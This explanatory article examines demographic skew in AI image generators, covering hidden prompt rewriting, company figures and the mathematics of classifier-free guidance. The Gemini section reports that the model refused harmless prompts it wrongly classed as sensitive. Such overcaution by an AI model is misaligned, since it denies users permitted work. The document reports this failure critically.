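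Another cleaning step removed far more of the data, almost a quarter of it. OpenAI deleted near-duplicate images to stop the model from copying them, but did not report how this affected words such as "woman".

DALL·E 2's default pictures were still skewed. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) took its examples of gender and racial bias, lawyers and flight attendants, from OpenAI's own "Risks and Limitations" document. OpenAI's researchers had already found that a version of *GLIDE* trained on filtered data tended to draw church-like buildings for "a religious place", and that classifier-free guidance strengthened the tendency. They compared pictures generated from the same random seed at different guidance scales. The example covers only buildings and a single prompt, but it shows that OpenAI had seen guidance, as well as filtering, add to a skew.

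### Words added to the prompt

In July 2022 OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 again. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique, applied "at the system level", for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population. It did not explain how the technique worked, but researchers soon noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling users, according to a New Scientist report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*.

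As evidence that the technique worked, OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it gave no underlying rates. If the figure is a ratio of two percentages, the rate before the change was at most about 8 per cent, but the rate afterwards could have been 12 per cent or 96 per cent. The figure also doesn't measure each group's share of the people shown, since one different face among several may be enough to give a user the impression of diversity.

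Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL·E independently. When their prompts named an occupation, it showed a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features. Other stereotypes persisted, particularly those linking race and nationality with poverty or wealth. The examples are again hand-picked, but the pattern is consistent with a correction that targets a particular kind of prompt and leaves the model's associations largely intact.

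OpenAI openly described how ChatGPT rewrites requests for DALL·E 3, using a language model to expand each one into a more detailed prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in early trial images were mostly white, young and female, and that the company then tuned ChatGPT to specify more varied people. OpenAI also loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly because the broad filters had removed so many pictures of women.

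The system card scores this rewriting by how well the prompts match OpenAI's intended behaviour. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Sending the prompt through a second, specially trained language model raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because the extra step made the product slower and more complex. These scores measure the text of the prompts, not the shares of demographic groups in the finished pictures.

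OpenAI also says that rewriting prompts can change their meaning, introduce biases of its own, or add people to a scene that should have none. Added words can also affect the wrong person. In a prompt about a female violinist and a male guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African did not change her in the same way.

DALL·E 3 has a second form of guidance that users cannot see. If a classifier flags a finished picture as sexually suggestive, the system reruns the prompt and uses that classifier to steer sampling away from such images. OpenAI had found that innocent prompts produced suggestive pictures of women in particular, so this step may change the share of women in the pictures or how they are depicted. The company published no figures on either.

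### Gemini in February 2024

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically implausible images. MobileSyrup reported racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white people among the Founding Fathers of the United States. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) described images of Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people at all. Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

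Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning did not make exceptions for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it classed as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

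Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). He announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a stricter launch process and more testing. Six months later, the report on Google's next image model, *Imagen 3* (2024), described tests for historical inaccuracies and for pictures that did not match a group the prompt named or implied. Google reported that the model behaved as users would expect but gave no numbers.

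Raghavan did not specify whether Google had tuned the image model, the chatbot that passed requests to it, or both. Gemini used a model called Imagen 2. In Google's later tests of Imagen 2 itself, about 67 per cent of the figures generated from general prompts about people looked masculine, and 69 per cent had one of the three lightest tones on the Monk scale. Unless that version differed greatly from the one in Gemini, the model on its own leaned towards light-skinned men, and the diverse soldiers came from something added for the product. However, the viral pictures are selected cases, so they cannot show how often Gemini depicted any group.

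### Two complaints about defaults

Critics of uncorrected defaults argue that a generator that produces white men nearly every time for the prompt "a doctor" adds a race and gender the user did not specify, and that other people appear only when users know to ask for them. Uncorrected output is not neutral either, since OpenAI's own filter had helped remove women from the training data.

A request for German soldiers in 1943 does not mention race, but its context largely settles the matter. Even without such a context, users may object to hidden corrections because they don't want a product to choose for them. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a developer who asked DALL·E 3 for a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay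 unspecified. Other users complained that characters changed ethnicity between the frames of a storyboard. These individual complaints don't show how often rewriting goes wrong.

Automatic rewriting can also lose details unrelated to demographics. Popular AI describes an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Rewriting reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58 per cent on this task.

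A product can avoid the historical errors and still vary the people in open requests if it can distinguish the two kinds of request. The dispute over who should appear in open requests is harder to resolve, because any correction needs a target. OpenAI's stated target in 2022 was the world's population. According to Popular AI, the philosopher Derek Leben extracted instructions from ChatGPT in December 2023 that set a different target, which was to assign ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone the following month.

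### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains the company's most detailed public figures on representation. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's image generator with DALL·E 3 on prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and prompts for groups, such as three construction workers, running each prompt 20 times.

| Measure | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
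|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

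GPT-4o's output is more varied on every summary measure, but the share of East Asian people fell, and the classifier placed no one shown by either model in the darkest skin category. OpenAI acknowledges that the output still favours men.

A single prompt with 79 per cent men and 21 per cent women would have an entropy of about 0.74, on a scale where 1 means equal shares, but GPT-4o's figure for one person is 0.27. If OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts, as its description suggests, most prompts must have produced pictures much more one-sided than the overall percentages, with some prompts leaning heavily towards women and more towards men.

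Counting the prompts that produced more than one gender is a lenient test, because a set of 19 men and one woman passes. A prompt that produces women in only 5 per cent of pictures on average would still pass about 64 per cent of the time. Even so, GPT-4o failed on more than half of its prompts for one person, showing the same gender in all 20 pictures.

The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference between two tests of DALL·E 3. In the early trial, which used requests written by users, the people pictured were mostly female. In the 2025 test, which used prompts chosen by OpenAI, 86 per cent of the people pictured alone were male. OpenAI had also changed the product between the two tests, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference.

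OpenAI also tested for the kind of error that Gemini made, using prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected pictures of a uniform group. GPT-4o's pictures matched that expectation 97 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for DALL·E 3. GPT-4o also produced more varied pictures than DALL·E 3 for open-ended prompts.

Google's figures for Imagen 3 come from a set of general prompts and a separate test with 100 pictures for each of 140 professions.

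| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine appearance, general prompts | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Three lightest Monk tones, general prompts | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| General prompts that produced only one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Feminine appearance, professions | 30% | 36% |
| Three lightest Monk tones, professions | 71% | 59% |
| Two darkest Monk tones, professions | 0% | 0.3% |

With Imagen 3, the proportion of prompts that produced figures of only one gender fell by more than two thirds, although the overall share of feminine figures rose by less than five percentage points. Women therefore appeared in response to many more prompts without becoming much more common overall. In the professions test, 86 per cent of the feminine figures looked under 35, compared with 60 per cent of the masculine ones.

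Google and OpenAI each used their own prompts and classifiers, so Google's 37.5 per cent and OpenAI's 21 per cent don't show that Imagen 3 is the fairer model. Neither company reported margins of error or compared the output with the training data.

OpenAI has since published less on the subject. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (*System Card*, April 2026) and 2.5 (*ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, September 2026) report how often the products block sexual, hateful or violent pictures, but give no figures for gender, race or skin tone. Independent audits such as Balestri's, which covered the earlier GPT Image 1.5, partly fill the gap.

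### What outsiders can check

Anyone can send a commercial generator the same prompt hundreds of times and count the people in the pictures. Auditors can also explicitly request a woman or a Black man to test whether the product can show them. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces returns the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt", as Popular AI notes. Auditors can use this field to separate pictures whose rewritten prompt specified a gender from those whose prompt left it to the image model.

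Auditors still cannot inspect the training data, sampler settings or filters, including any filters that act on finished pictures. Asking the chatbot why it drew a certain person does not help much, because its answer may not describe what the system did. Developers can change the instructions at any time, so an audit's results may apply only to the weeks when it was done.

GPT-4o's image generator and DALL·E 3 may also differ in architecture. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, while OpenAI describes GPT-4o's generator as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture as a sequence of pieces, each predicted from those before it. Differences in how often each demographic group appears in their images therefore cannot be attributed to guidance scale.

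Rewriting prompts can completely hide an effect of guidance. Suppose an image model shows 22 per cent women for "a lawyer" without guidance and 12 per cent at its default guidance scale. Suppose also that a product adds "female" or "male" to some prompts, each equally often, and that the images always match the added word.

| Prompts that the product rewrites | Women, no guidance | Women, default guidance | Visible effect of guidance |
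|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 12% | −10 points |
| Half | 36% | 31% | −5 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Rewriting prompts can even reverse the effect of guidance. Suppose a product adds "female" to half of its prompts and "male" to the other half, and the unguided model generates a woman for 90 per cent of the "female" prompts and a man for all of the "male" ones. Without guidance, 45 per cent of the people shown would be women. Guidance strong enough to make the model follow both words every time would raise that share to 50 per cent, although the same guidance lowers it by 10 points when the prompt is only "a lawyer". A share measured on a deployed product includes the effects of filters and rewritten prompts, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of guidance unless someone changes the guidance scale and holds the rest of the system fixed.

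## What the mathematics of guidance predicts for a minority

If the rest of a generator stays fixed, the guidance formula predicts how a group's share of the images should change with the guidance scale. The prediction depends on the group's share with the prompt and its share with an empty prompt, a figure that audits rarely report.

### The log-odds formula

Up to a constant, Bayes' rule turns the target of guidance, p(x) · p(c | x)^w, into

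p(x | c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

where p(x | c) is the probability of image x with the prompt c, and p(x) is its probability with the empty prompt. Above w = 1, the exponent of p(x) is negative, so an image loses probability for being common without the prompt.

Suppose that images differ only in whether they show a woman or a man. Raising each group's share to these powers and dividing women by men gives the odds of a woman. In logarithms, the result is

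log-odds at scale w = w · (log-odds with the prompt) + (1 − w) · (log-odds without it)

If a model generates women in 30 per cent of images for a prompt without guidance, and its unconditional branch generates them in 50 per cent, the odds of a woman are 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 with the prompt and 1 without it. At w = 3 the guided odds are 0.429³ × 1⁻² = 0.079, so women's share falls to 7.3 per cent. If the unconditional branch instead generates women in 63 per cent of images, its odds are 1.70, the guided odds are 0.429³ × 1.70⁻² = 0.027, and women's share falls to 2.6 per cent.

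Guidance can also turn a majority into a minority. If women make up 55 per cent of images with the prompt and 63 per cent without it, the guided odds are 1.222³ × 1.70⁻² = 0.63, which gives a female share of 38.6 per cent.

| Women with the prompt | Women without it | Predicted at w = 3 | Predicted at w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 63% | 2.6% | below 0.01% |
| 55% | 63% | 38.6% | 12.4% |
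| 30% | 20% | 55.7% | 93.4% |

In the bottom row, women are a minority both with and without the prompt, but guidance makes them the majority because the prompt increases their share. Guidance magnifies the difference between the prompted and unprompted shares. That difference can favour a minority, as it does here, but it often favours the majority because a prompt that produces mostly men usually produces a higher proportion of men than the empty prompt does.

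The figure of 63 per cent comes from FLUX.2. Kim and colleagues inferred it without counting any unprompted pictures. According to the formula, guidance leaves a share unchanged only when it is the same with and without the prompt. They therefore compared women's shares at a low and a high guidance scale for many occupations, fitted a curve, and found the share that guidance would leave unchanged. The same method gave 61 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3. In a toy test where the true value was 50 per cent, it gave 45, so these estimates could easily be several points out.

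With more than two groups, each group's guided share is proportional to its prompted share to the power w times its unprompted share to the power 1 − w. Suppose a prompt gives 60 per cent white, 30 per cent Asian and 10 per cent Black faces, while the empty prompt gives 70, 20 and 10. At w = 3 the predicted shares are 36, 56 and 8 per cent. The largest group shrinks, and the Black share also falls, even though the prompt did not change it, because the Asian share grows so much.

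### Images that differ in more than group

Real pictures of women lawyers also differ from one another, and some fit the prompt better than others. Kim and colleagues derive a more general formula for this case:

odds at scale w = (odds without the prompt) × (average of f^w among women) / (average of f^w among men)

Here f is p(c | x), a measure of how well an image fits the prompt. The formula averages f to the power w, so a few images that fit very well count for more as the scale rises.

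An invented example shows how this can reduce the share of a group that starts out equal. Women and men each make up half of the unprompted images. Every image of a woman has a fit of 0.5, while half the images of men have a fit of 0.2 and half a fit of 0.8. The average fit is 0.5 for both groups, so women make up 50 per cent at w = 1, and the simple log-odds formula predicts no change as w rises. But at w = 3 the cubed fits average 0.125 for women and 0.26 for men, so women's share falls to 32 per cent. At w = 7.5 it is about 6 per cent. If the best-fitting pictures of lawyers mostly show men, guidance can therefore reduce the share of women even when the prompt alone does not.

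Kim and colleagues also prove that the target keeps the same group shares at every scale if the fit has the same distribution, not just the same average, in each group.

### Why the sampler misses its target

Both formulas describe the distribution that guidance was designed to sample, but Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guidance samples a different one. The two differ because guidance adds noise to the original distributions and then reweights them at each noise level, whereas sampling the intended distribution would require predictions for noisy versions of images that had already been reweighted.

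In the simplest example, two classes of image never overlap, so every finished image in the requested class fits the label perfectly. Reweighting by fit therefore changes nothing at any guidance scale. But in a test with two separate squares of points, stronger guidance concentrated the samples towards the side of the requested square furthest from the other square.

The cause lies in the noisy stages, where heavy noise makes the classes overlap and a point between them could belong to either. The predictions with and without the label differ at such a point, and guidance amplifies the difference, pushing the point away from the other class. The push fades once the point clearly belongs to the requested class, but by then the point may have overshot. At high guidance scales, it moves past the edge of the class before returning.

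The main theorem covers two classes on a line, with the requested class between α₁ and α₂ and the other class between −α₂ and −α₁. For a large enough guidance scale w, the sample lands close to the outer edge, α₂, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. The width of the region around that edge shrinks only like 1/√(ln w), which falls from 0.66 at w = 10 to 0.38 at w = 1,000. A companion theorem replaces the intervals with bell curves centred on 1 and −1. These have no outer edge, and for large w nearly all samples lie beyond about √w.

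These theorems concern variety within a class, not demographic groups. How guidance changes each group's share depends on where the group lies in the class's interval. Suppose women occupy the 30 per cent of the interval nearest the other class, and men occupy the rest. Women would make up 30 per cent of the target distribution at every guidance scale, but strong enough guidance would leave almost none in the samples. If women occupied the outer end instead, they would make up nearly all the samples.

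Chidambaram and colleagues also construct cases in which arbitrarily small errors in the model's predictions send strongly guided samples outside the range of real images. The errors are in regions that ordinary sampling rarely reaches, but an overshooting path passes through them. This plausibly explains the distorted pictures that users get at very high guidance scales.

The proofs apply to one dimension and very large guidance scales, and the tests on images support them only in part. On MNIST handwritten digits, whose classes are nearly separable, samples showed the same overshoot and return, and the best-looking ones came at w = 4 (3 in the paper's notation). On ImageNet, where the classes overlap more, the overshoot did not appear even at w = 25, although samples kept moving toward their class.

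Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give an exact formula for the gap between target and output when the sampler is deterministic:

actual distribution ∝ p(x | c)^w · p(x)^(1−w) · exp(−½ · w(w − 1) · D(x))

D(x) adds up the squared difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, weighted by noise level, along the path that ends in image x. Images whose paths cross regions where this difference is large become less likely. In the example with two separate classes, the target is flat, so this factor alone determines where the samples land. Paths that end near the other class pass through the region where the two predictions differ most, so the samples end up on the side of their own class farthest from the other.

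The correction is zero at w = 1, and its coefficient, ½ · w(w − 1), grows from 3 at w = 3 to about 24 at w = 7.5. Whether it helps or harms a minority depends on the paths that lead to that group's images, and group shares alone are not enough to work those out.

### A model with an exact solution

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, avoid the sum over paths by choosing a case they can solve. The images for a prompt form several clusters, each a bell curve of the same shape and all equally far from a common centre. The unconditional branch is one bell curve at that centre. They chose it because images generated without a prompt look much worse in practice, which suggests that the unconditional branch captures only a coarse version of the data. At scale w, the output density is

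W(x) · Σ πₖ · N(x; μ̄ + w(μₖ − μ̄), wΣ)

where πₖ is the share of cluster k without guidance, μₖ its centre, μ̄ the common centre and Σ the spread. N is the bell curve. The sum moves each cluster w times as far from the centre, which exaggerates the features that distinguish it, and leaves the cluster shares unchanged. Any change in the shares therefore comes from W(x), which is proportional to

exp(−((w − 1) / 2w) · ‖z(x)‖²)

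where z(x) is the starting noise that grows into x. This factor is largest for the image grown from zero noise and falls for images that need larger noise. Guidance thus concentrates the output around one central image.

The exact solution provides a check on the log-odds formula. In this example, there are two clusters of width 1, with women at −3 and men at 3, and 30 per cent of the images show women at w = 1. The unconditional branch is centred on 0 and favours neither group, so the log-odds formula predicts 7.3 per cent women at w = 3, as in the table above. In the exact solution, a run ends among the women only if its starting noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, is below about −0.52 · √w, so the share of women is the probability of drawing such a value.

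| w | Noise needed to end among the women | Women, log-odds formula | Women, exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −0.52 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | below −0.91 | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 | below −1.17 | 1.4% | 12.0% |
| 7.5 | below −1.44 | 0.2% | 7.5% |

The log-odds formula correctly predicts which group gains, but it greatly exaggerates the minority's loss. At w = 7.5, it predicts about one woman in 600 images, while the sampler would produce about 45.

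Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that, however high the scale, W(x) never falls off faster than a bell curve of fixed width around the central image, so guidance does not reduce the output to a single picture. This limit does not stop a minority's share from shrinking. In the example, the clusters move apart as w grows, the women's cluster ends up far from the central image, and women's share keeps falling towards zero.

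The team tested the theory on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version of FLUX.2 and models they had trained on ImageNet, generating 10,000 images per prompt or class at each guidance scale. As predicted, stronger guidance moved each cluster further along its own distinguishing direction, with no net movement along random directions. Within clusters, the images were skewed towards the centre.

A separate test on FLUX.2 measured the proportions of two modes, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. Pure zero noise gives flat or striped pictures, because training never included such an input. The team therefore removed only the coarse structure from random noise and used the mode that appeared in the resulting images as the prediction. They then made 512 images per prompt at guidance scales (w) from 1 to 12. For prompts that began close to an even split, the predicted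 mode's share grew as guidance rose, but the other mode still appeared at w = 12.

The clearest examples come from the five prompts with the largest increases, so they don't show the effect's typical size. None of them involved demographic groups. In the model, the unconditional branch is equally far from every cluster, so the model cannot represent a branch that favours women, as FLUX.2's appears to. The model also doesn't cover the bottom three rows of the table of log-odds predictions. Pfrommer and colleagues call their own assumption of a shared spread unrealistic.

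### What the training data contributes

A rare group is at a disadvantage even without guidance, because a diffusion model's early estimates average over the training images. Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026), in *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, split this average by group, weighting each group by its frequency. If 10 per cent of the images show women and the rest show men, the early estimate gives men nine times the weight of women.

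One test trained a small model on a 10 to 90 sample of two clusters that should have been equally common. The estimated cluster weights were 0.12 and 0.88, close to the training proportions, so the model reproduced the skew in its training data but showed no sign of amplifying it.

Fixed weights are accurate only when the image is almost pure noise. Pfrommer and colleagues' general formula shows that the exact weight also depends on how well the current noisy image matches each group. If a faint pattern is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a noisy picture of a woman as in one of a man, women's weight rises from 10 to 12 per cent. When that ratio reaches 100, the weight is 92 per cent. A few runs therefore move towards the rare group and stay there, so a perfect unguided model keeps the group's share at 10 per cent. A low starting weight explains why a group stays rare, but not why it would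 become rarer than in the training data.

Guidance changes these starting weights. At the noisiest step, each prediction is an average over the groups, and the guided prediction combines the two averages. With 30 per cent women for the prompt and 50 per cent without it, women's weight at w = 3 is

3 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.50 = −0.10

while men's weight is 1.10. (This again assumes that the images differ only by group.) Guidance has turned a small pull towards the women's pictures into a slight push away from them. With 63 per cent women in the unconditional branch, the weight is −0.36. A negative weight does not mean that no women appear, since the starting noise can still carry a run to their side, but it takes more unusual noise to do so.

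### Shares change early, variety narrows late

The log-odds formula, its general version and the weighted average concern the loss of a group's share. The theorems of Chidambaram and colleagues concern the loss of variety within a class, which affects group shares only when the groups occupy different parts of the class. Pfrommer and colleagues' solution covers both losses, because the same factor moves images between clusters and within them.

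In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) divide sampling into three stages and place the two losses at different points in the process. Their model also has several clusters for the prompt and a single bell curve for the unconditional branch.

While noise is high, guidance pulls every run towards w times the average of the clusters, weighted by their shares. If the women's cluster is at −3 with a 30% share and the men's is at 3 with 70%, the average is 1.2. At w = 3 the pull is towards 3.6, beyond the men's cluster. Runs that might have ended among the women start to drift away before the image has any visible content.

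In the middle of sampling, the clusters separate and each run settles into one of them. Guidance barely favors either cluster at this stage. Jin and colleagues prove for two clusters that the smaller one has a region that does not depend on the guidance strength w, and that any run entering this region stays with that cluster. Strong guidance early in sampling makes the smaller cluster rare because few runs then reach this region.

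Late guidance draws runs within the same cluster closer together than they would be without it. The share of women no longer changes, but the women look more alike.

Jin and colleagues' experiments on large image models support this division. Strong guidance in the early steps reduced the overall diversity of the images. When guidance was strong in the late steps, runs that differed only by a small disturbance ended with nearly the same fine details. The experiments did not count demographic groups, and the two-cluster theorems assume an unconditional branch that favours neither cluster.

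If this division between early and late steps holds for images of people, weakening guidance only in the early steps should bring back some of the missing women without making them more varied. Weakening it only in the late steps should make the women more varied without increasing their number. A constant guidance scale especially reduces the minority's share because guidance has more effect in the early steps. Jiang and Ma calculate that in a standard noise schedule, the factor that multiplies guidance varies roughly a hundredfold and is largest when the image is still mostly noise.

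## Experiments on models whose training shares are known

Guidance formulas start from the shares a model produces without guidance, which in a web-scale generator already reflect several influences. Researchers can separate these influences by training a small model on data they have skewed themselves. For example, they can give 90 per cent of handwritten zeros a red background, train a model on these images, and measure amplification directly by comparing the share of generated zeros that are red with the original 90 per cent. The model receives only a digit label, so there can be no mismatch between captions and prompts. Software can identify background colour almost without error, but not gender or race. Researchers can also keep the trained network fixed and change one sampler setting, so that any change in the shares must come from that setting.

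### Coloured digits, faces and lawyers

Roos and colleagues ran a broad set of such tests. In Biased MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. A chosen percentage of the images follow this rule, and the rest get another digit's colour at random. In BFFHQ, a collection of face photographs, nearly all the "young" faces are women's and nearly all the "old" ones are men's. They also gave a web-scale model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They measured the aligned share, the percentage of images that follow the rule in the training data or, for the lawyer prompt, show a man.

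The aligned share rose with the guidance scale for both digits and faces. It was lower than the share in the training data at low scales with few steps, and higher at high scales. The same trained network could therefore reduce or amplify the skew, depending only on the sampling settings.

For the digits, this result comes from a version with only two classes, red and green, because the ten-colour version behaved strangely under strong guidance. At w = 13 (12 in the paper's notation), the colours of digits 0 to 5 became more dominant, those of 6 to 8 weakened, and grey, the colour of 90 per cent of the nines in the training data, disappeared. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes each image away from the average of all classes, and the average of the ten colours is close to grey. The log-odds formula predicts instead that guidance strengthens grey, since grey is far more common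 among nines than among digits in general. A group can evidently lose its majority under guidance if its members look like the average of all classes.

The BFFHQ results are harder to interpret because the paper gives two values for the skew in the training data. The text and one figure caption give 95 per cent, while two other captions give 99.5 per cent. Both of those captions describe runs with an older sampler, so the team may have used two versions of the dataset, or one value may be an error. The aligned share rises with guidance in either case, but whether a given share counts as amplification depends on which value is correct. A model that produced 97 per cent aligned faces would have amplified a 95 per cent skew by 2 points or reduced a 99.5 per cent skew by 2.5 points. If the skew was 99.5 per cent, the aligned share could rise by at most half a point, which may be why changing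 the number of steps in the older sampler produced no amplification.

### The number of steps and the timing of noise

When the team varied only the number of steps, between 6 and 250, the share of men in Stable Diffusion's images of lawyers rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent. The share of women fell by three quarters, from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even at 250 steps, where the team kept about 670 images, the 95 per cent interval for a share of 1.3 per cent runs only from about 0.6 to 2.5 per cent.

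Two results count against the possibility that poor images at low step counts confused the software that labelled gender. There were so few women that mislabelling a few blurred men would have noticeably inflated women's share. But as the number of steps grew, an automatic score of image quality soon levelled off while the share of men kept rising. The software's gender labels also stayed stable when the team added noise to real BFFHQ faces.

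The digits showed the same trend, sometimes more strongly. In one experiment, the aligned share rose from 46 to 74 per cent as the number of steps increased. The caption gives the training share as 99.5 per cent, but the text illustrates the result with images from a model trained at 70 per cent. The 70 per cent figure fits better, because the team describes the skew as reduced at few steps and amplified at many.

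In the small models, however, the number of steps mattered when the sampler added fresh noise between steps but made almost no difference with a deterministic sampler. The number of steps still had an effect in the lawyer experiment, which used a deterministic sampler, so the digit results do not fully explain what happened in Stable Diffusion.

On the digits, the noise level fell from 80 to 0. Fresh noise added between levels 40 and 5 raised the aligned share, while fresh noise added above 40 or below 5 barely changed it. Above 40 the image has no colour yet to change, and below 5 the colour is already fixed. An observer could first guess the final background colour at about level 15. Adding more fresh noise produced fewer of the rare images, although the team had expected it to produce more.

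Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured this kind of timing more directly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. He paused 320 half-finished images at 12 noise levels, restarted each 12 times with different noise, and recorded what appeared. The choice between a vehicle and an animal settled at about twice the noise level of the choice between one animal and another. A background colour fills much of a digit image, so it probably settles early. A person's apparent sex may depend on smaller details and settle later, which would make the sensitive noise levels lower. A rare group may also settle later than a common one, since *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that strongly outnumbered classes become recognisable only at lower noise levels.

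### Why the number of steps could change a share

Roos and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. First, with few steps, numerical errors early in sampling may carry runs away from the learned distribution, and later steps then turn these runs into realistic images of rarer kinds. Second, fresh noise can make a run jump from one path to another. Most paths lead to the majority, so most jumps should land there, and more steps give more opportunities to jump.

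The argument about jumps is incomplete because jumps can be much more likely towards the majority without increasing its share. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs are heading for the majority and 100 for the minority. If a minority run has an 18 per cent chance of switching and a majority run has a 2 per cent chance, 18 runs move in each direction and the split stays the same. With a perfect network and very small steps, a sampler that adds the right amount of noise reproduces the training shares exactly, so amplification also requires errors in the network or the sampler.

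In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain more precisely how sampling errors arise. When two groups look very different, the best way to remove the last traces of noise from an image hardly depends on how common each group is. Information about the shares appears mainly at intermediate noise levels, where the groups still overlap. A sampler that passes through those levels in a few large steps can get the shares wrong even when every finished image looks right.

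One team tested a model trained on handwritten digits, of which 40 per cent were ones and 60 per cent eights. With a standard noise schedule and 100 steps, the relative error in the output's share of ones was at most 1 per cent. The team then sampled from the same model with an altered schedule that made the process about ten times less sensitive to the shares. The relative error rose to 31 per cent, or about 12 percentage points, while the images looked about as good as before. The team designed the altered schedule to fail, so this error is not typical. But errors also grew in a test on simple mathematical clusters, where the team used the exact formula instead of a network. A sampler can therefore distort group shares without guidance or any fault in the model.

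### Which setting shows what the model learned?

The same network can produce 95 or 99 per cent male lawyers depending on the number of sampling steps, so it is unclear which figure describes the model. Roos and colleagues argue for using the figure obtained by solving the sampling equations exactly, which in practice means using a very large number of steps. By that standard, close to 98.7 per cent of the lawyers Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates are male, and a run with 6 steps understates the skew.

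This answer holds only for a given sampler and guidance scale. Adding steps makes a guided sampler follow the guided equations more closely, but it doesn't remove the effect of guidance. On the digits, deterministic and stochastic sampling from the same network also gave different shares at high step counts. With a perfect network both would match the training data, but an imperfect network's output distribution depends on the sampler. Splitting a representation gap into model bias and guidance bias therefore requires using the same sampler and number of steps at both guidance scales.

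More steps don't always increase a skew, either. Khilar found that on CIFAR-10, a stochastic sampler with 256 steps roughly doubled the imbalance between classes compared with more careful sampling from the same network. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result on coloured digits, because CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of every class. Any sampling error therefore creates an imbalance, whereas in skewed data an error that spreads the runs more evenly reduces one.

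### Turning the effect of guidance around

Kim and colleagues designed an experiment with coloured digits to isolate the effect of guidance. The digits stand for occupations, and their colours, red and green, stand for gender. The share of red images rises in equal steps from 20 per cent for one digit to 80 per cent for another, so the data include strong and weak skews towards each colour. Half of all the images are red.

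Without guidance, the shares in the output were within about 2 percentage points of those in the training data. The gap widened as the guidance scale rose, so guidance accounts for most of the amplification in this model. About two thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest scales tested. The log-odds formula also predicts an early change for strongly skewed digits. A 20 per cent share of red should fall to 5.9 per cent at w = 2, but by only a further 4.3 points at w = 3, because little red remains.

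A digit's share of red without guidance also strongly predicted its share at w = 5. A straight line in log-odds, the form the formula predicts, explained 95 per cent of the variation between digits.

The most informative part of the experiment used classifier guidance. Kim and colleagues trained one classifier on the original digits and another on a copy with the colour shares reversed, so that a digit with 20 per cent red images in the original had 80 per cent in the copy. They then guided the same diffusion model with each classifier. For a digit that is mostly green in the original data, a green background raises the original classifier's probability for that digit, so guidance adds more green. With the reversed classifier, a red background raises the probability, so guidance adds red. Switching classifiers reversed the direction of amplification, although the diffusion model and its training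 data stayed the same.

This is strong experimental evidence that, as the log-odds formula implies, guidance favours whichever group the guiding signal associates with the label, even if that group is not the majority.

### Amplification without guidance

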